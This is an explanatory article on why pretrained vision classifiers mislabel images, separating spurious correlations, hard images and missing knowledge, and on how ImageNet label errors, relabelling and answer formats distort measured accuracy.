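# Diagnosing failures of pretrained vision classifiers: spurious correlations, difficult images and missing world knowledge

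## Pretrained vision classifiers and three causes of their errors

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "polar bear" or "suspension bridge". A pretrained vision classifier has already learned from a large, general collection of images before it is used for a particular task. Its users may train it further on pictures from that task or use it unchanged. Biologists use such models to sort photographs from automatic cameras, and medical researchers have tried them on X-ray scans. A model may mislabel a picture because it relies on something that merely tends to appear alongside the object, because the picture is hard to read, or because it never learned what it needed to know. These causes can produce the same wrong label, but they need different remedies.

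Much of what researchers know about these mistakes comes from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million images hand-labelled with more than 20,000 categories. An annual contest that began in 2010 used about 1.2 million of the images, in 1,000 categories. This smaller set is called ImageNet-1k, and an "ImageNet score" usually means a score on it. The early contests allowed five guesses per image. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), all five of the 2010 winner's guesses were wrong on 28.2% of test images, compared with 2.25% for the 2017 winner. The common measure now is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's highest-ranked label matches the answer key.

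### How three kinds of classifier arrive at a label

The classic design is a neural network with one output per class. Its earlier layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and the last layer turns that vector into one score per class. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. The basic design cannot answer "none of these". ImageNet-1k has no class for seagulls, as Kisel, Volkov and colleagues note in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), so a network with those 1,000 outputs will mislabel a seagull.

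CLIP is the standard example of a vision-language model, a model that learns from images paired with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of pictures and text from the internet. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each produces a vector. During training the encoders receive a batch of N pairs, and the training procedure pushes up the similarity of the N true pairs while pushing down that of the N² − N mismatched ones. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a short text for each candidate label, typically "A photo of a {label}." CLIP then picks the label whose text vector points most nearly in the same direction as the image vector. For an image x with vector v, and label texts with vectors t₁ to t_C, the probability of label c is

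$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(s \cdot \cos(v, t_c)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp\big(s \cdot \cos(v, t_j)\big)}, \qquad \cos(v,t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

Here s is a scaling factor that CLIP learned in training, and *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives its value as 100. A factor that large turns small differences in cosine into large differences in probability. For example, if the only candidates are "antelope" and "cow", and their texts have cosines of 0.28 and 0.26 with a picture, the scaled scores differ by 2, and CLIP gives antelope 88% and cow 12%. These probabilities are relative to the candidate labels, so if "antelope" were removed from the list, CLIP would give cow 100% for the same picture.

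A multimodal language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, takes an image and a question and answers in words. The evaluator must then turn those words into a label, and the choice of method strongly affects the score. Kisel and colleagues compared letting the model name the object freely, giving it four options, and listing all 1,000 class names in the prompt. On one sample of 625 images, the older model GPT-4o scored 99.6% when the three wrong options were random and 74.7% when it had the full list. Models also answer with names that are not on the list, as GPT-4o did for 5.3% of images and the open model LLaVA-OneVision did for 26.8%. LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% when such answers counted as wrong and 52.7% when each was matched to the nearest class name by comparing text vectors, so about nine points of its apparent error came from the scoring.

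In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) tested all three kinds of classifier on ImageNet-1k, first against the original labels and then against a version that their annotators had corrected.

| Kind of classifier | Model | Top-1, original key | Top-1, corrected key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output per class | EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| Vision-language model | SigLIP 2 (giant) | 86.7% | 89.0% |
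| Multimodal language model | GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% |

The corrected answer key accepts any correct label for an image that shows several objects, so it is more lenient as well as more accurate. EVA-02 scores hardly any higher with it, perhaps because a model trained on ImageNet's labels has also learned the habits of the people who made them. An investigator has to correct label mistakes before counting model errors, and even then a top-1 score doesn't show how a model reached its answers.

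### Where the idea of shortcut learning came from

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed three photographs of cows to a commercial labelling service. It correctly labelled the cow in an alpine pasture with 0.99 confidence. For one cow on a beach, it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For the other cow on a beach, the only animal label it returned was "mammal".

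The paper's main experiment is better evidence than three photographs. The researchers took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on pictures from ten camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. The network misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from the same ten places, and 41.04% of pictures from nine other places in the same region with much the same mix of species. The background differed at the new places, but so did the lighting, the camera and the angle, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

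Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, named the wider pattern shortcut learning. They defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Their toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but it fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and shape, because it had learned position instead of shape. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since moons are smaller. All three give the same answers on new pictures with the same layout, so telling them apart requires a change such as moving a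 star.

The idea already existed under other names, including "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's face. Geirhos and colleagues connected these with the case of a pneumonia detector that worked well on scans from the hospitals it was trained on but surprisingly badly on scans from others. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had higher rates of it than others.

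"Shortcut" and "spurious correlation" have overlapping but slightly different meanings. A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the data between a label and a feature that does not belong to the labelled object, such as the link between polar bears and snow. The feature is called a spurious cue, and a model that relies on it has taken a shortcut. But Geirhos and colleagues also count naming animals by coat texture alone as a shortcut, even though the coat is part of the animal.

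### Three causes, defined by what would correct the answer

The star-and-moon test suggests that we can define the cause of an error by changing one thing, keeping the rest the same, and checking whether the classifier then answers correctly.

An error is due to a spurious correlation if removing or altering the correlated cue, such as the background, corrects it. Either the presence or the absence of the cue can cause the error. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, found that one CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears photographed on snow and 70.91% of those on grass. They selected backgrounds that showed a large gap, so the difference should not be taken as typical. If the model misses a bear on grass, replacing the grass with snow tests whether the background caused the error.

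An error is due to difficulty if a clearer view corrects it. The model has learned the class, but the image gives weak, ambiguous or unusual evidence for it. Beery and colleagues list what makes camera-trap pictures hard: poor light, motion blur, camouflage, bushes in the way, and an animal that is very small in the frame or so close that only part of it shows. When biologists sorting these pictures cannot identify an animal in one frame, they look for a clearer frame in the same burst.

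An error is due to missing world knowledge if supplying a name, a description or a reference picture corrects it. Radford and colleagues found a simple example in a collection of pet photographs. One label was "boxer", which can mean a dog or an athlete, and CLIP's text encoder had no context to distinguish the two. Adding "a type of pet" to the label texts helped on that collection. How to supply the knowledge depends on the classifier. CLIP can be given a better label text, and a multimodal language model can be given a fuller prompt. A network with fixed outputs cannot take text input, so it needs labelled pictures, either for further training or for comparing the new image with its closest matches.

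Missing knowledge also covers cases where a model has the knowledge but cannot use it. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, trained a simple classifier on the internal features of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early multimodal language model. This classifier labeled 77.1% of ImageNet images correctly, while the best method they tried for getting labels from the language model itself was correct on 47.6%.

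A hypothetical example shows how the definitions work together. A camera trap photographs a hirola, a rare East African antelope, at dusk beside a water trough. Given twenty label texts, including "hirola" and "cow", CLIP labels the photo "cow".

One test is to replace the trough with dry grass and leave the animal and the light unchanged. If the classifier's answer changes to "hirola", the trough was a spurious cue, presumably because so many captioned photographs show cattle next to troughs. It would be wise to also paint out a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image, since any edit might change a close decision.

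If the answer is still "cow", CLIP can be tested on a frame the camera took an hour earlier, in full daylight, with the same animal in the same pose beside the same trough. If CLIP classifies that frame correctly, the dim light at dusk caused the error, because CLIP evidently can tell a hirola from a cow when the image is clear enough.

If the daylight frame also comes back as "cow", missing knowledge is the likely cause. The investigator returns to the dusk picture and changes the label text from "a photo of a hirola" to one that adds "a tan antelope with lyre-shaped horns". For a fair comparison, the text for "cow" should get a description of about the same length. If CLIP now answers correctly, the picture contained enough information, and CLIP had failed to connect the name with the animal's appearance. A network with ImageNet-1k's outputs has none for hirola, so editing the picture could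 never produce the right answer.

In practice, errors will often have more than one cause. Dusk may hide so much of the animal that the classifier relies on the trough, and then either adding light or removing the trough would correct the answer. In that case, it is better to report both causes than to pick one. For an unfamiliar animal in bad light, the classifier may need both a clearer view and a description.

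Some edits also change two things at once. Beery and colleagues trained and tested a second classifier on pictures cropped to the animal. Its error was 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones, less than half the error with whole pictures. But cropping removes background cues and also makes the animal larger in the frame, so either change could explain the improvement.

### Recognition knowledge and factual knowledge

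Recognition knowledge is knowing what a thing with a given name looks like. The boxer and hirola examples require this kind of knowledge. Factual knowledge covers other facts about the thing, such as where a species lives. Most classification needs only recognition knowledge. A classifier also needs factual knowledge when two labels fit the thing's appearance and other information, in the picture or attached to it, would let the classifier infer which label is right.

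Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found such a picture while checking a model's apparent mistakes on ImageNet. The model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no obvious taxi markings. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis, and found the same car model and licence plate design, so they concluded that the model was right. Its correct answer doesn't show that it used similar reasoning, since simply associating yellow cars with taxis would have produced the same answer.

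Volkov and colleagues describe a photograph of a snake that ImageNet labels as a Saharan horned viper. The snake is a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost identical to the viper to a non-expert. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A classifier that receives only the pixels could not trace the photograph. A snake specialist might not need to, and for someone who can see the difference, the case is one of recognition.

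When a model fails to recognize an object, it can also seem to lack facts about it. Zhang and colleagues wrote factual questions about objects in ImageNet pictures and found that a model answered them 11.8% better after training on ImageNet's labels. It probably got some of them wrong earlier because it had misidentified the object.

### Basic measures

A subgroup is a set of test images that share a label and another property, such as polar bears on grass. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. For the polar bears, this is 70.91%. An average can easily hide such a low figure. If nine in ten of the bears stood on snow, overall accuracy would be about 95%.

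Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. Moving to a new camera location is a mild example. *WildIng* (2026) studies animal recognition across a larger shift, between the African savanna and the deserts and woodland of the American Southwest.

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The softmax formula makes the confidences across classes add up to one for any picture, but it doesn't guarantee calibration.

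Abstention means declining to answer and passing the case to a person, usually when confidence falls below a set threshold. It helps only if wrong answers tend to come with low confidence. A dim, blurred photo of a hirola might well get 40% for "cow" and go to a biologist. If the trough raised "cow" to 95%, the wrong label would be accepted without review.

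## Removing label mistakes before counting model errors

Changing the background, the light or the label text can explain an error only if the classifier made one. Suppose the animal beside the trough was actually a cow that a volunteer had mislabeled as a hirola. CLIP would correctly answer "cow" with or without the trough, in daylight, and probably with the longer description too. An investigator who trusted the volunteer's label would rule out the trough and the dusk, then wrongly attribute CLIP's answer to missing knowledge.

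Such cases collect among a model's apparent errors, because a model that recognises what is in a picture will fail on most of the wrong labels and on few of the right ones. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the pictures on which researchers usually test. About 11% of all the labels were wrong. Among the images that one ResNet-50 (an older standard network) got wrong, the share was 28%, and among the images that all 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers got wrong, it was 61%. The relation behind these figures is

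$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

where θ is the share of wrong labels among the apparent errors, π their share in the whole set, f the share of images that count as errors, and c the share of wrongly labelled images that count as errors. For the ResNet-50, f was about a quarter, so c comes to roughly 0.28 × 0.25 / 0.111, or 63%. The same arithmetic gives about 20% for correctly labelled images.

Collecting the images that every model gets wrong, in order to study hard cases, therefore yields mostly bad labels. Only 11% of the images that all 66 classifiers missed had a correct label, a single labelled object, and no prediction that matched anything in the image.

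### The 2022 review of one model's mistakes

Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed every apparent mistake that a network with 3 billion parameters made on 20,000 validation images. An earlier panel had listed the acceptable labels for each image. The network scored 96.3% on multi-label accuracy, which accepts any label that is correct for something in the picture, and made 676 apparent mistakes. In 221 of these, it gave a label that no earlier model had given, so nobody had judged whether that label was correct.

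Five reviewers judged each of the 221 cases, discussed every split vote and then took the majority. Sometimes one reviewer had found evidence that the other four had missed. In 140 cases they decided that the network was right or the original label was wrong. They then reviewed the other mistakes and overturned more, including some of the earlier panel's decisions. In total, 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%) were correct, unclear or badly labelled, which left 378. Multi-label accuracy rose to 97.9%.

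For example, one picture had the label "tape player" and the network answered "cassette", which was also in the picture. Another had the label "bee" and the network answered "fly". The insect was a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly.

The proportion was similar for a second, more accurate model, so the result doesn't seem specific to one model. Of the second model's 198 unreviewed answers, 92 were correct or involved a problematic image. The proportion was also similar on ImageNetV2, a later test set collected in the same way as ImageNet, where 47 of 100 sampled mistakes no longer counted as mistakes.

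The review had two weaknesses. The panel could see the model's answer and confidence while judging, which may have swayed them. They also looked only at images where a model's answer differed from the label, so they missed any where both were wrong in the same way. A review like this can therefore only raise the model's score.

### Relabelling all 50,000 images

Volkov and colleagues released ReImageNet, a corrected set of labels, in 2026. Their annotators relabelled every validation image, whether or not a model had failed on it, so they could also catch label mistakes that a review of only the model failures would miss. The original labels mostly came from the search queries used to find the images. Crowd workers then saw each image with its proposed label and confirmed or rejected the label.

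Volkov and colleagues took the opposite approach. They trained seven annotators, who first looked through the pictures in each class and wrote down what it really contained, which was often not what its name suggested. For instance, the class "ear, spike, capitulum" should contain spikes of grain, but most of its pictures show corn. The annotators worked on groups of related classes, averaging about ten per group, so that classes people confuse came up together. In each image, they drew a box round every object from the 1,000 classes that a person would notice straight away. They had a "not sure" button and another for images with no ImageNet class. They had first tried to label everything visible, but the labels for objects a few dozen pixels wide depended on how hard each annotator looked.

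| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class, the same as the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One class, different from the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several classes, not including the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet-1k class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The original label is wrong in the second, fourth and fifth rows, which total 6,036 images, or about 12%. This includes the 3.8% with no class. Images with several classes make up 33.3%.

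These counts are not final: a verification pass is still under way, and the annotators are not experts on wildlife. 

Earlier relabelling projects found several classes in only 11% to 22% of images. Guo compared ReImageNet with ReaL, a 2020 relabelling, and found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. The original labels are wrong for 15.7% of images according to ReaL, and for 11.1% according to ReImageNet, excluding its unsure cases.

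### Why models trained on ImageNet's labels gain least

On the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet class, GPT-5.4 gained about five points with the new key and EVA-02 gained almost nothing. The table of counts helps explain the difference. The new key changes nothing on the 28,685 images in the first row. On the 15,279 images where the old label is one of several, a model's score can rise but not fall. On the 4,150 images where the annotators replaced the old label, a model gains if it predicted a new label and loses if it predicted the old one.

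EVA-02 lost about as much as it gained from the relabeling. It matched the old label on about 43,940 images. At most 42,570 of those images kept their old label, judging by EVA-02's accuracy on such images under the new labels. At least 1,370 or so must therefore be among the 4,150 images whose old label was rejected, so EVA-02 gave the rejected label on at least a third of them. The same subtraction gives no minimum for GPT-5.4.

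Some of that agreement could come from real visual similarity, since a sidewinder does look like a horned viper. But if that were the only cause, EVA-02 should still have outscored GPT-5.4 on the mislabelled images, because it was far better on the others. On single-class images whose original label was right, EVA-02 scored 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 80.9%. On those whose original label was wrong, EVA-02 scored 35.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 46.1%. EVA-02 probably learned the labellers' habits from ImageNet's training images, which were labelled the same way as the test images.

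Kisel and colleagues report that nearly all the pictures in ImageNet's class "black-footed ferret", an endangered wild species, show domestic ferrets. When an expert relabeled 159 pictures from four weasel-family classes, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 84.3% and EVA-02's from 73.6% to 80.5%, putting GPT-4o ahead. The sample is small and comes from a part of ImageNet known for bad labels, but it shows that label mistakes can change which model scores higher.

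### How the answer format changes the score

For multimodal language models, the question format can affect scores more than label corrections do. In tests by Kisel and colleagues, correcting the labels changed GPT-4o's score by 6.0 points. Several format choices changed scores by more than that, as these results against the original labels show.

| Choice of format | Model | Score with the first option | Score with the second option |
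|---|---|---|---|
| Four options: random wrong ones, or ones EVA-02 often confuses | GPT-4o | 99.6% | 90.7% |
| Full class list in the prompt, or free answer matched to the nearest class | LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 62.0% |
| The same choice | GPT-4o | 75.4% | 70.9% |
| Answer with a class number, or with a class name | LLaVA-OneVision | 7.7% | 42.6% |
| One image per request, or ten | LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 27.2% |
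| Ten images of mixed classes per request, or ten of one class | GPT-4o | 75.8% | 86.0% |

LLaVA-OneVision did better with free answers and GPT-4o with the list, so no format suits every model. The last row matters when pictures are stored in one folder per class, because a request may then hold ten pictures of the same class. The model tends to give all ten the same label, which raises its score without any improvement in recognition. Chance variation is much smaller than any of these gaps. Over 31 repeated runs, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's average was about ±0.2 points.

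Multiple choice with random wrong options also hides label mistakes. On pictures of a single class whose official label was wrong, GPT-4o still chose that label almost every time, because the other three options fit the pictures even less well. An investigator could take the 99.6% score as evidence that the labels are good, even though bad labels could not be detected with this test.

### Estimating label errors in derived test sets

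Many other test sets use ImageNet's classes, and relabelling them all would take years. Volkov and colleagues estimate the label errors in these sets from the agreement of two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, which tend to make different mistakes. If both models give the same answer and it differs from the official label, the label is suspect. But sometimes both models make the same mistake, so the method needs an estimate of how often that happens.

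ReImageNet supplies it. ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 web photographs, from 200 of the classes, that ResNet-50 networks had misclassified. On ordinary ImageNet pictures of those classes, when the two models agreed, their shared answer was wrong by the corrected key 2.57% of the time. On ImageNet-A they agreed on 3,541 pictures, and their shared answer differed from the official label on 14.80% of these. The estimate is

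$$(14.80\% - 2.57\%) \times 3{,}541 \approx 433 \text{ images}$$

The models contradicted the label on about 524 pictures. About 91 of those would be the models' own shared mistakes, and the remaining 433, or 5.8% of ImageNet-A, are label errors.

Volkov and colleagues call this estimate a lower bound because it counts no label errors among the 3,959 pictures on which the models disagreed. But it is a lower bound only if the models share mistakes no more often on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet. That may not hold, since ImageNet-A consists of pictures chosen because a classifier failed on them. If the rate of shared mistakes were twice as high, at 5.14%, the estimate would drop to 342. The method also counts a label as an error when it is correct but incomplete and both models name another object in the picture. This should matter less for ImageNet-A, whose makers chose clear photographs of single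 objects.

Guo checked the 5.8% figure by having one annotator label a sample of ImageNet-A blind, and found that 10% of the labels were wrong, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%. So 5.8% is believable as a minimum. Two vision-language models acting as judges found only 4.0% and missed most of the errors the annotator found, which is a reason not to leave the checking to models.

The check does cast doubt on Volkov and colleagues' conclusion that derived test sets amplify ImageNet's errors. They base it on disagreement rates that are 1.7 to 5.8 times as high on the derived sets as on ImageNet. But they measured the ImageNet rate against corrected labels and the others against uncorrected ones, so the ratio would exceed one even if the derived sets were no worse. Guo's 10% for ImageNet-A is no higher than the 11.1% for ImageNet. ImageNet-Hard, another set of pictures that a model had failed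 on, is certainly worse, since 32% of the pictures it took from ImageNet have no correct label.

The same method gives 293 label errors among the 13,334 pictures (2.2%) in CounterAnimal, the dataset Wang and colleagues used to compare polar bears on snow and on grass. These are far too few to explain the 27-point accuracy gap between the two backgrounds, unless they cluster in one group.

### Annotators who see a model's suggestions

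The annotators of ReImageNet saw suggestions from models as they worked, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these may have influenced their labels. If so, the new labels favour models that resemble the ones making the suggestions, which may account for some of the gain for multimodal models.

In an earlier experiment, Kisel and colleagues took pictures on which GPT-4o disagreed with their annotators' corrections and asked annotators to look again. This time the annotators saw GPT-4o's answer, another model's answer, the original label and the first correction, in random order and with the sources hidden. In about half of the disputed cases they adopted GPT-4o's answer, either alone or alongside the earlier label. GPT-4o may have caught real mistakes, or seeing a plausible name may have been enough to persuade the annotators. It is hard to tell which, though a comparison group that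 looked again without any suggestions would have helped.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, found that flawed labels can make a model's help look better than it is. They asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without advice from a classifier trained on labels from the same collection. Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the advice. Three readers then graded the X-rays without seeing the labels or the advice, and as a panel they judged 23 of the 50 indeterminate. On the other 27, measured against the panel's grades, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. The readers often disagreed before they conferred, so their grades are not certain either. Even so, a student who copies the classifier's mistake is marked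 correct whenever the labels contain the same mistake.

### A procedure for a private dataset

A team with its own pictures and labels can do the following before it starts to explain any errors.

1. Look through the pictures in each class and write down what the class contains. List the names that count as equivalent, and add options for "not sure", "none of these" and in-between cases. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) recommends in-between labels because they let annotators choose with more confidence.
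2. Search for identical pictures with different labels, which takes no annotators at all. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 ImageNet validation images that were also in the training set, every one of them under a different label.
3. Fix the answer format, shuffle the pictures and run the classifier. For a multimodal language model, read through the answers that match no label.
4. Draw one random sample from the pictures where the classifier disagrees with the key and another from those where it agrees, then mix them. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) warns that reviewers stop inspecting the items that a system has not flagged, so nobody should be able to tell which sample a picture came from.
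5. Have two people label each picture without seeing the key, the classifier's answer or each other's labels. Save those labels, and only then show the key and the classifier's answer, unnamed and in random order. The X-ray study also recorded a first answer before showing the advice, which makes it possible to count how many people changed their minds. Keep corrections easy to enter: in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checking tables that an AI system had filled in let more errors stand when they had to supply the correction themselves.
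6. Take disputes to a specialist or a panel, and leave undecided pictures out of the error count. Keep the old labels and score the classifier on both keys, since relabelling can introduce new errors, as *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) points out.

Suppose a team has 10,000 labeled camera-trap pictures and its classifier disagrees with the labels on 1,200 of them, for an apparent accuracy of 88%. The team reviews 300 of the disagreements and finds that the classifier was right in 105, or 35%. It also reviews 300 of the agreements and finds 6, or 2%, where the label and the classifier are both wrong. At these rates, the classifier was right in about 420 of the 1,200 disagreements and wrong in about 176 of the 8,800 agreements. It therefore made about 1,200 − 420 + 176 = 956 errors, so its accuracy is about 90.4%. The 176 is the less certain estimate, because 6 in 300 is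 compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 4%.

If the team had reviewed only the images where the classifier and the label disagreed, it would have estimated the accuracy at 92.2% and missed the errors where both were wrong in the same way. Some of those errors may be the kind the team is looking for. For example, a hurried volunteer and the classifier might both mistake an animal for a cow because it stood beside a trough. The spurious cue would have misled both, but the classifier's answer would count as correct because it matched the label.

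## Sorting the remaining errors by type

Correcting the labels leaves a smaller set of wrong answers, which can then be sorted by type. Vasudevan and colleagues did this for the 378 mistakes that remained after their review of the 3-billion-parameter network. Their panel compared the network's answer with each picture and its accepted labels, then assigned the mistake to one of four types. These types describe how the answer relates to the picture. They help an investigator decide what to test, but they are weaker evidence about causes than their names suggest.

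### The four types

In a fine-grained error, the model confuses two similar classes. For example, the network classified a wall clock as a sundial. These errors also occur when a class has vague boundaries, such as ImageNet's "bakery", which covers any baked good as well as the shop.

A fine-grained error with an out-of-vocabulary object occurs when the picture contains something that ImageNet has no class for, and the model picks a similar class. One picture labeled "syringe" also showed a chinchilla. ImageNet has no chinchilla class, and the model predicted "hamster".

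In a spurious correlation error, the model predicts an object that isn't in the picture, apparently because the picture shows things that usually appear with it. For example, the model labeled a picture of a desk, a monitor and a mouse "desktop computer", though no computer was in view.

In a non-prototypical error, the object belongs to its class but looks unlike most members and more like the class the model predicted. For example, the model classified an odd-looking stove as a hamper. It makes the same kind of error on puppies, because most pictures of a dog breed show adults.

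The panel also sorted a sample of the network's mistakes on ImageNetV2 and all the mistakes of a second model, Greedy Soups, whose top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is slightly higher (90.9% against 89.5%).

| | First model, ImageNet | First model, ImageNetV2 | Greedy Soups, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes sorted | 378 | 53 | 249 |
| Fine-grained | 64.0% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Fine-grained, out-of-vocabulary | 14.3% | 9.4% | 10.4% |
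| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | 15.1% | 12.9% |
| Non-prototypical | 7.9% | 9.4% | 7.6% |
| Rated as major | 40.7% | 41.5% | 35.7% |

None of the differences between the columns is statistically significant. The two models failed on partly different pictures, since Greedy Soups was right on 209 that the first model got wrong. Perhaps the mix of error types depends more on ImageNet's class list, with its many dog breeds, than on the model. In that case, a team with camera-trap pictures should expect a different mix.

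The spurious share, 13.8%, needs the most care to interpret because the panel's definition also covers answers that are neither similar to the right class nor obviously linked to the surroundings. In some examples, the network seems to have ignored the surroundings and given an answer that makes no sense in the scene, which is nearly the opposite of relying on a background. The share is therefore not an estimate of how many mistakes a spurious cue caused.

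Vasudevan and colleagues looked for better evidence in the training data by finding, for several of these mistakes, the ten ImageNet training pictures whose feature vectors were closest to that of the misclassified picture. For one mistake involving dishwashers, eight of the ten showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. For another involving a hammer, all ten showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other hammer in the validation set was upright or outdoors. The pose and setting may well have led the network to answer "shovel", but a hammer standing upright outdoors is also unusual, so the panel could just as well have called the mistake non-prototypical.

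### Severity, and which mistakes repeat

The panel rated a mistake as major if a person who understands the class definitions would find it obviously wrong, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for pieces of dough. A minor mistake is subtler, such as "Great Pyrenees" for a kuvasz, another large white dog. The ratings measure how obvious a mistake is, not how much harm it would do, so confusing two similar mushrooms would probably count as minor even if one were poisonous.

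Vasudevan and colleagues built a small test set, ImageNet-M, from the major mistakes. They started with 155 pictures on which the first model had made a major mistake and kept the 68 on which at least three of four differently trained models had done so. Greedy Soups gets 19 of these right. The best of the four, a vision-language model that never trained on ImageNet's labels, gets 24 right despite having the lowest overall accuracy of the four. A related model that trained on those labels and wasn't used to choose the pictures gets 42. The original four models' low scores mean little, since the researchers chose the pictures because those models failed on them.

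The panel found that most pairs of confused classes appeared only once or twice. The two most common pairs, American chameleon with green lizard and Madagascar cat with indri, appeared five times each. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) reports far more repetition for vision-language models on fine-grained datasets, where 94.2% of wrong answers repeated a confusion that the model had already made on other pictures. The two results are probably compatible, because a few hundred mistakes spread over 1,000 classes will seldom repeat a pair, while a weaker model on a set of similar birds will often make the same mistake. A repeated confusion gives an investigator many pictures on which to test one explanation, but the repetition itself fits any of the three causes.

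### An automated version

A panel cannot review every new model. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduces a program that sorts the errors and applies it to 962 models. For each answer that differs from the original label, the program goes through six steps and stops at the first one that applies.

1. Class overlap. The answer counts as correct if its class means the same as the labelled class or includes it. A "tusker" is any animal with tusks, so the program accepts "tusker" for an African elephant. It doesn't accept "African elephant" for a picture with the label "tusker", which might show a boar.
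2. Missing labels. The answer counts as correct if the corrected labels include it. One picture with the label "ox" also shows a barn and a fence, so all three answers are right. Missing labels account for up to 60% of a model's apparent errors.
3. Fine-grained errors. The researchers went through the 1,000 classes by hand and put those that an untrained person might confuse into 161 groups, which they call superclasses. A superclass has between 2 and 31 classes, and 74 classes belong to none. If the answer and a correct label share a superclass, as "cornet" and "French horn" do, the error is fine-grained.
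4. Out-of-vocabulary objects. CLIP finds the ten training pictures that look most like the misclassified one. If none of them has a label from the answer's superclass, the program moves on. Otherwise it collects possible names for the object, both from that superclass and from nearby entries in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. CLIP then scores the names against the picture. If the best name is not an ImageNet class, the error is out-of-vocabulary.
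5. Non-prototypical examples. The program checks whether the picture is on the list of such examples that Vasudevan and colleagues' panel drew up.
6. Spurious correlations. The program checks whether the answer and a correct label are on a list of 1,019 pairs of classes that tend to appear together.

Peychev and colleagues call whatever is left a model failure, meaning an error that the program cannot explain.

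Two examples illustrate the fourth step. A model answered "bicycle-built-for-two" for a picture labeled "suit". Four of the ten similar training pictures had labels from the answer's superclass, and the names that CLIP scored highest, such as "safety bicycle" and "velocipede", are not ImageNet classes. The program therefore classified the error as out-of-vocabulary, meaning that the model had no exact label for the bicycle. Another model answered "shopping basket" for a barrow. CLIP's highest-scoring name was "shopping cart", which is an ImageNet class, so the program did not classify this error as out-of-vocabulary. Both classifications depend on CLIP, which also makes mistakes.

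The researchers built the list of pairs for the sixth step from ReaL, the 2020 relabelling of ImageNet. They collected 13,090 pairs of labels from 6,622 pictures that had more than one label and were outside the set used to test the models. They then dropped pairs from the same superclass and pairs that appeared only once. The list catches errors such as the answer "ski" for a picture that shows a ski mask and mountains but no skis.

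This step can miss a spurious correlation in several ways. Both members of a pair have to be ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-1k has no class for grass, snow or watermarks. Peychev and colleagues also chose to ignore errors caused by the absence of a cue. When CLIP fails to recognise a polar bear because the bear is standing on grass instead of snow, the step can't detect the spurious correlation because no object in the picture is associated with the wrong answer.

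The order of the steps also affects the counts. Peychev and colleagues arranged them from least to most severe, so an error that fits several types is assigned the least severe one. Suppose a model calls the polar bear on grass a brown bear. The two classes presumably share a superclass, so the program would record a fine-grained error at the third step and never reach the sixth, even if putting the bear on snow would have corrected the answer. This rule suits the study's purpose, which was to count the errors that no mild type could explain, but it lowers the count of errors attributed to spurious correlations.

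### How the mix changes with accuracy

The 962 models range from AlexNet, released in 2012, to models pretrained on billions of pictures. As accuracy rises, the share of errors that the program cannot explain falls. For the best models, the program explains up to 85% of the errors that remain after the first two steps. Peychev and colleagues conclude that better models make fewer and milder mistakes. All the models predate 2024, so these trends may not hold for newer ones.

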